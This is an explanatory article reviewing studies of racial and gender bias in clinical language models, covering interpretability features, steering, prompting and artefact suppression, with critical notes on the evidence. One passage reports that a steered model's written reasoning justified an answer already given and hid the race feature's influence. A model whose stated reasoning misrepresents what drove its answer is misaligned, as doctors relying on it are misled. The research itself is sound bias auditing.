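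Two aspects of the design make the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose α on 100 separate cases to maximize the share of "Yes" answers divided by perplexity, so they picked the strength that produced the most "Yes" answers without garbling the text. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, so strengthening it may have added violence to the hidden state directly, although the researchers describe the experiment as changing only the patient's race. The result is good evidence that the model links Black identity with violence, but it doesn't measure how much a patient's race alone changes the answer.

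The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none. In one example, the steered model listed the patient's race as African American, answered "Yes", and then cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning justified an answer the model had already given. A doctor reading it would see no sign that the race feature had changed the answer.

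### Repairing invented patients

Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce the bias. They asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition, 500 times per condition, and counted how many were Black. They repeated the test with the race feature set to zero, and separately with an added instruction to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Feature removed |
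|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gestational hypertension | 2 billion | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Removing the feature lowered the share by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 18 for the instruction. Black patients were still heavily represented, and the researchers set no target for the shares. They also didn't test how much removing a random feature would change the shares.

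Two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still reproduce race and gender stereotypes, according to HospiMedica's *Study Reveals Persistent Race and Gender Bias in Medical AI Models*, a report in the hospital trade press. Researchers at Flinders University in Australia found the stereotypes in 36,000 patients that the models invented.

### Repairing answers about real notes

The repair largely failed on four tasks closer to hospital use. In three of them, the model read an account of a real hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of a condition. Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each account that differed only in the stated race. For the cocaine task, they used accounts that mentioned cocaine but not "cocaine abuse", which would have revealed the answer. In the fourth task, Q-Pain, the model decided whether to offer pain relief to patients who should all have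 received it.

The racial gap is calculated from the difference between the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No", which is the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" over "No". The gap is this difference for the Black version minus the difference for the white version. A gap of 0.15 means the odds of "Yes" are e^0.15, or 1.16, times as high for the Black version.

| Task | Model | Cases | Racial gap | Odds multiplied by | Change in overall preference after removing race features |
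|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 437 | +0.15 | 1.16 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2 billion | 229 | +0.18 | 1.20 | 1.1% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 223 | +0.51 | 1.67 | 2.9% |
| Pain relief | 2 billion | 100 | +0.17 | 1.19 | 0.01% |
| Pain relief | 9 billion | 100 | −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant. The two models had opposite biases on pain relief, with the smaller one favouring Black patients.

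For this test the researchers removed every feature whose clinical description concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The last column shows how much this changed the preference for "Yes" or "No", as a fraction of its original size. It doesn't show the change in the racial gap, which could close without much change in the overall preference. Removing the features narrowed the gap by 0.05 (about 10%) for fibroids and 0.03 (about 17%) for gestational hypertension, and left the other three gaps unchanged. Removing race features from five consecutive layers worked no better.

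Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine task it overcorrected, making the model more inclined to answer "Yes" for white patients. The instruction is therefore worth trying as a way to reduce bias before training a dictionary or using an existing one.

Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs* quotes Ahsan saying that the autoencoder lights up when race informs an output. The study doesn't support using the autoencoder to detect racial influence on realistic tasks, where removing the race features hardly changed the answers. An active race feature is a reason to test for bias, for example by changing the stated race, but it doesn't establish that race affected the answer.

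### Why race is hard to remove

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race has a compact representation in simple tasks, but is spread out and entangled with clinical concepts when a model reads a real note. For example, suppose cocaine use has the direction (1, 0) and race the direction (0.6, 0.8). A patient who uses cocaine has the hidden state (1, 0), whatever their race, and its dot product with the race direction is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the race direction leaves (0.64, −0.48), which reduces the cocaine component by 36%. Leaving the cocaine direction alone preserves the clinical information, but also its association with race. An auditor would then have to check every clinical feature for such associations, which Ahsan and Wallace say defeats the purpose of the tool.

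*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, also found that race is spread out within the models. It used activation patching on four general models, without an autoencoder. One of them, OLMo-7B, made 98% of invented patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, female, although the true figure in US studies is about 64%. The researchers ran "The patient is Male" through the model, took the output of the small network in layer 18 at the word "Male", and inserted it at the last token of the disease's name in the original prompt. After they doubled its strength, every invented patient was male. The same patch taken from "prostate cancer" worked equally well, so the model represents gender even where the text only implies it.

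Patching race at a single layer worked less well in most of the models. The table gives the share of invented patients who had the intended race, averaged over three races.

| Model | Condition | One layer | One layer, strengthened | Neighbouring layers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hepatitis B | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Sarcoidosis | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Hepatitis B | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
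| OLMo-2-32B | Sarcoidosis | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

These results explain why removing features at one layer of Gemma might do little, but not why removing them at five layers also failed. Part of the reason may be that Google trained the dictionary on general text and on the base version of the model, so it may miss race information that only appears when the instruction-tuned version reads hospital notes. Ahsan and colleagues also cite work from 2022 showing that models can tell a patient's race from notes with every explicit mention removed, and a handful of features named after ethnic groups would not capture that remaining information.

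### Correcting answers without finding the feature

Instructions are not a dependable fix either. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each of 16 diseases was present in a set of discharge summaries, describing the patient once as male and once as female. Gender is irrelevant to diagnosing any of these diseases, but the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and most often for hypertension. They changed the gender in the prompt but not in the note, so one prompt in each pair probably contradicted the note's pronouns, which may explain some of the changed answers.

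All three prompting strategies tested made the model less accurate overall. An instruction to be objective corrected 20.5% of the wrong answers but made 3.6% of the right ones wrong. The model originally had about seven times as many right answers as wrong ones, so this was a net loss of 83 correct answers. Two methods that steer the hidden states, using examples that differ only in gender, had net gains of 3 and 19 correct answers.

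Their own method adjusts the model's answer scores without looking for the feature responsible. At each layer, it converts the hidden state of the last token directly into scores for "Yes" and "No". If an early layer and the final layer favour the same answer, and the preference grows between them by more than a set amount, the method pushes the final scores towards that answer. If both layers favour "Yes" but the preference doesn't grow enough, it pushes them towards "No". It leaves all other answers unchanged.

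The method corrected 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the right answers wrong, for a net gain of 201 correct answers. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. The method is useful where nobody knows which irrelevant detail is affecting the model, but it doesn't help an auditor identify that detail.

### Suppressing documentation features during training

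Mu and Chen removed features related to note formatting instead of demographics, and did so while training the model. Their method, Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning (CAST), targets the features that Gemini labelled in all three runs as formatting or de-identification artefacts unrelated to death. It uses the delta form to subtract these features' contributions from the hidden states at the dictionary's layer. The layers up to that one stay frozen, and the later layers of ClinicalBERT or Clinical-Longformer learn to predict death from the altered hidden states, so they can't learn to use the artefact features.

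The unanimity rule excluded about half of the features that at least one run had flagged. The remaining features include line breaks, semicolons in lists, ticked boxes, and the placeholders that replace names and dates in MIMIC. The bracketed placeholders in the published examples come from MIMIC-III, while MIMIC-IV uses underscores, so suppressing these features probably had little effect on the MIMIC-IV notes that Mu and Chen used for the prediction task.

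### Scoring each feature's contribution

CAST also includes a score for how much each remaining feature contributed to a prediction. The exact method would remove each feature in turn and rerun the upper layers, which takes thousands of runs per note. The score A_j(x) for feature j on note x estimates the same quantity from a single forward and backward pass:

A_j(x) = Σ_t z_{t,j} (∇_t s(x) · d_j)

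Here s(x) is the logarithm of the predicted odds of death, and ∇_t s(x) is its gradient with respect to the hidden state of token t. Suppose a feature has strengths of 2 and 3 on two tokens, and moving along its direction changes s(x) at rates of 0.05 and 0.02, respectively. Its score is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.16. Removing the feature should lower the predicted odds of death by about 15%, since e^−0.16 ≈ 0.85. The estimate is exact only if s(x) changes at a constant rate as the feature is removed.

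Mu and Chen compared the scores with exact removal on 30 notes, using about 180 features per note. The rank correlation averaged 0.976, so the score puts features in nearly the right order. The sizes of the scores were less accurate, with a mean relative error of 0.38. The score is reliable for choosing which features an expert should examine, but less reliable for showing a doctor how much a finding added to a patient's risk.

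The paper's main list of features that raise the predicted risk looks sensible and includes palliative care, metastatic cancer and acute kidney failure. However, the longer list in its appendix begins with a feature for a soft abdomen, usually a normal finding, which has an average score of +0.21, compared with +0.18 for palliative care. A feature for improving symptoms also raises the risk (+0.09). Either the feature names are wrong or the model is using something that accompanies these phrases, such as a detailed examination. The standard heading "major surgical or invasive procedure" lowers the predicted risk, but it was not suppressed because Gemini had described it as a clinical finding.

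### Mortality results

The table gives the AUC for predicting death within 30 days on held-out MIMIC-IV notes. In the text-deletion baseline, Mu and Chen removed the visible artefacts from the notes before ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model and layer | Fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.8320 | 0.8550 | 0.8579 | 0.8382 |
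| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.8246 | 0.8230 | 0.8428 | 0.8422 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.8666 | 0.8570 | 0.8740 | 0.8641 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.8556 | 0.8370 | 0.8523 | 0.8531 |

CAST significantly outperformed fine-tuning in four of the eight comparisons, three with ClinicalBERT and one with Clinical-Longformer. It did slightly worse with the Matryoshka dictionary on both Clinical-Longformer layers and with the TopK dictionary at layer 8.

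Deleting the artefacts from the text achieved nearly 90% of the largest gain, in which the AUC rose from 0.8320 to 0.8579. But deletion lowered the AUC in the other three rows, so it isn't a reliable substitute. Its uneven results also cast doubt on all the small differences in the table. Deletion raised ClinicalBERT's AUC by 0.023 when the researchers trained only the layer above 11, but didn't raise it when they trained the layers above 8. Random variation between training runs could be that large, and every model in the table comes from a single run. The significance tests resample the test patients, so they don't account for this variation.

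When deaths are rare, precision–recall AUC is more sensitive than ROC AUC to how many alarms are correct. CAST did not significantly improve it in any of the eight comparisons. CAST's risk estimates were often more accurate than those from fine-tuning. Its best Brier score was 0.051, against 0.082 for the corresponding fine-tuned model, but this is still worse than the 0.035 from giving every patient the average risk.

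Another experiment gives better evidence that the artefact labels are meaningful. Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artefact and mortality-related features in ClinicalBERT. Predictions improved when they blocked the artefact features and got worse when they blocked the mortality-related ones. They had no random set for comparison, but Gemini had labelled nearly 80% of all features mortality-related, so a random set would have been similar to the mortality-related set. The artefact features were therefore less useful to the model than typical features.

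The method is meant to keep a model accurate where documentation differs. If suppression achieved this, CAST should lose less accuracy on the MIMIC-III notes, which use older templates, than fine-tuning does.

| Model and layer | Fall in AUC, fine-tuning | Fall in AUC, CAST with TopK |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
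| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

CAST lost more in three of the four settings. It still had the higher AUC on MIMIC-III in three of them because it started higher. The researchers conclude that its gains transfer cleanly, but these figures don't suggest that it made the models less dependent on one period's documentation. The paper gives no MIMIC-III results for the text-deletion baseline.

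### Who decides what counts as an artefact

Both kinds of audit need a list of features that the model should not use, but documentation and demographics can carry real clinical information. For example, CAST suppressed a feature that responds to ticked boxes. Its example passage is a form with "yes" ticked for whether some services were considered. The box is a formatting detail, but if the services were hospice or home care, the tick is relevant to survival.

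The word "refused" is a harder case. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, found it 15.4 times per 10,000 tokens in MIMIC-III notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients. A patient who refuses dialysis is more likely to die, so the word is useful for predicting mortality. If doctors write "refused" for some patients and "preferred to wait" for others, the same feature also reflects the doctor's attitude.

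Soetan also tested ClinicalBERT itself, by hiding a word in 98 sentences from the notes and changing the patient's stated race and gender. The model gave "refused" a lower probability for Black women than for white men, the opposite of the pattern in the notes. Of 32 significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction from the notes, and Soetan concludes that the model mostly creates its own bias instead of inheriting it. That conclusion is too strong. If the differences had nothing to do with the notes, about 16 would be in the opposite direction by chance, and 21 isn't clearly more than that. The counts also seem to come from a small sample, since "agitated" never occurs in the notes about Asian patients. A safer conclusion is that word counts in the training notes don't reliably predict a model's associations, so auditors have to test the model directly.

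Whether race is an artefact depends on the model's task. Northeastern University's article gives gestational hypertension as an example where race can matter, because the condition is more common in people of African descent. Ahsan and Wallace treat race as irrelevant to the same condition when the task is to find evidence in one patient's record. They also don't aim for demographic parity, which requires a model to give positive answers equally often for every group, because this could mean ignoring real differences in disease.

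Few people have checked these feature lists. Ahsan and Wallace inspected their race features by hand and removed false positives. One feature they kept was described as "Russian ethnicity or speaking Russian", but they found that it responded to ethnicity in general. They don't report a review by clinicians. Gemini alone chose the features that CAST suppresses. Mu and Chen recommend expert review of that list and separate results for different patient groups before any clinical use.

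Separate results for each patient group matter because suppression could improve predictions on average but worsen them for a minority. If a ward that mostly treats one group uses its own form, removing the features for that form could make predictions worse for those patients, with almost no effect on the overall AUC. Both studies also used patient notes only from the Boston hospital. No one has published a test at a hospital with different forms, which would show whether CAST removes the dependence on local documentation.
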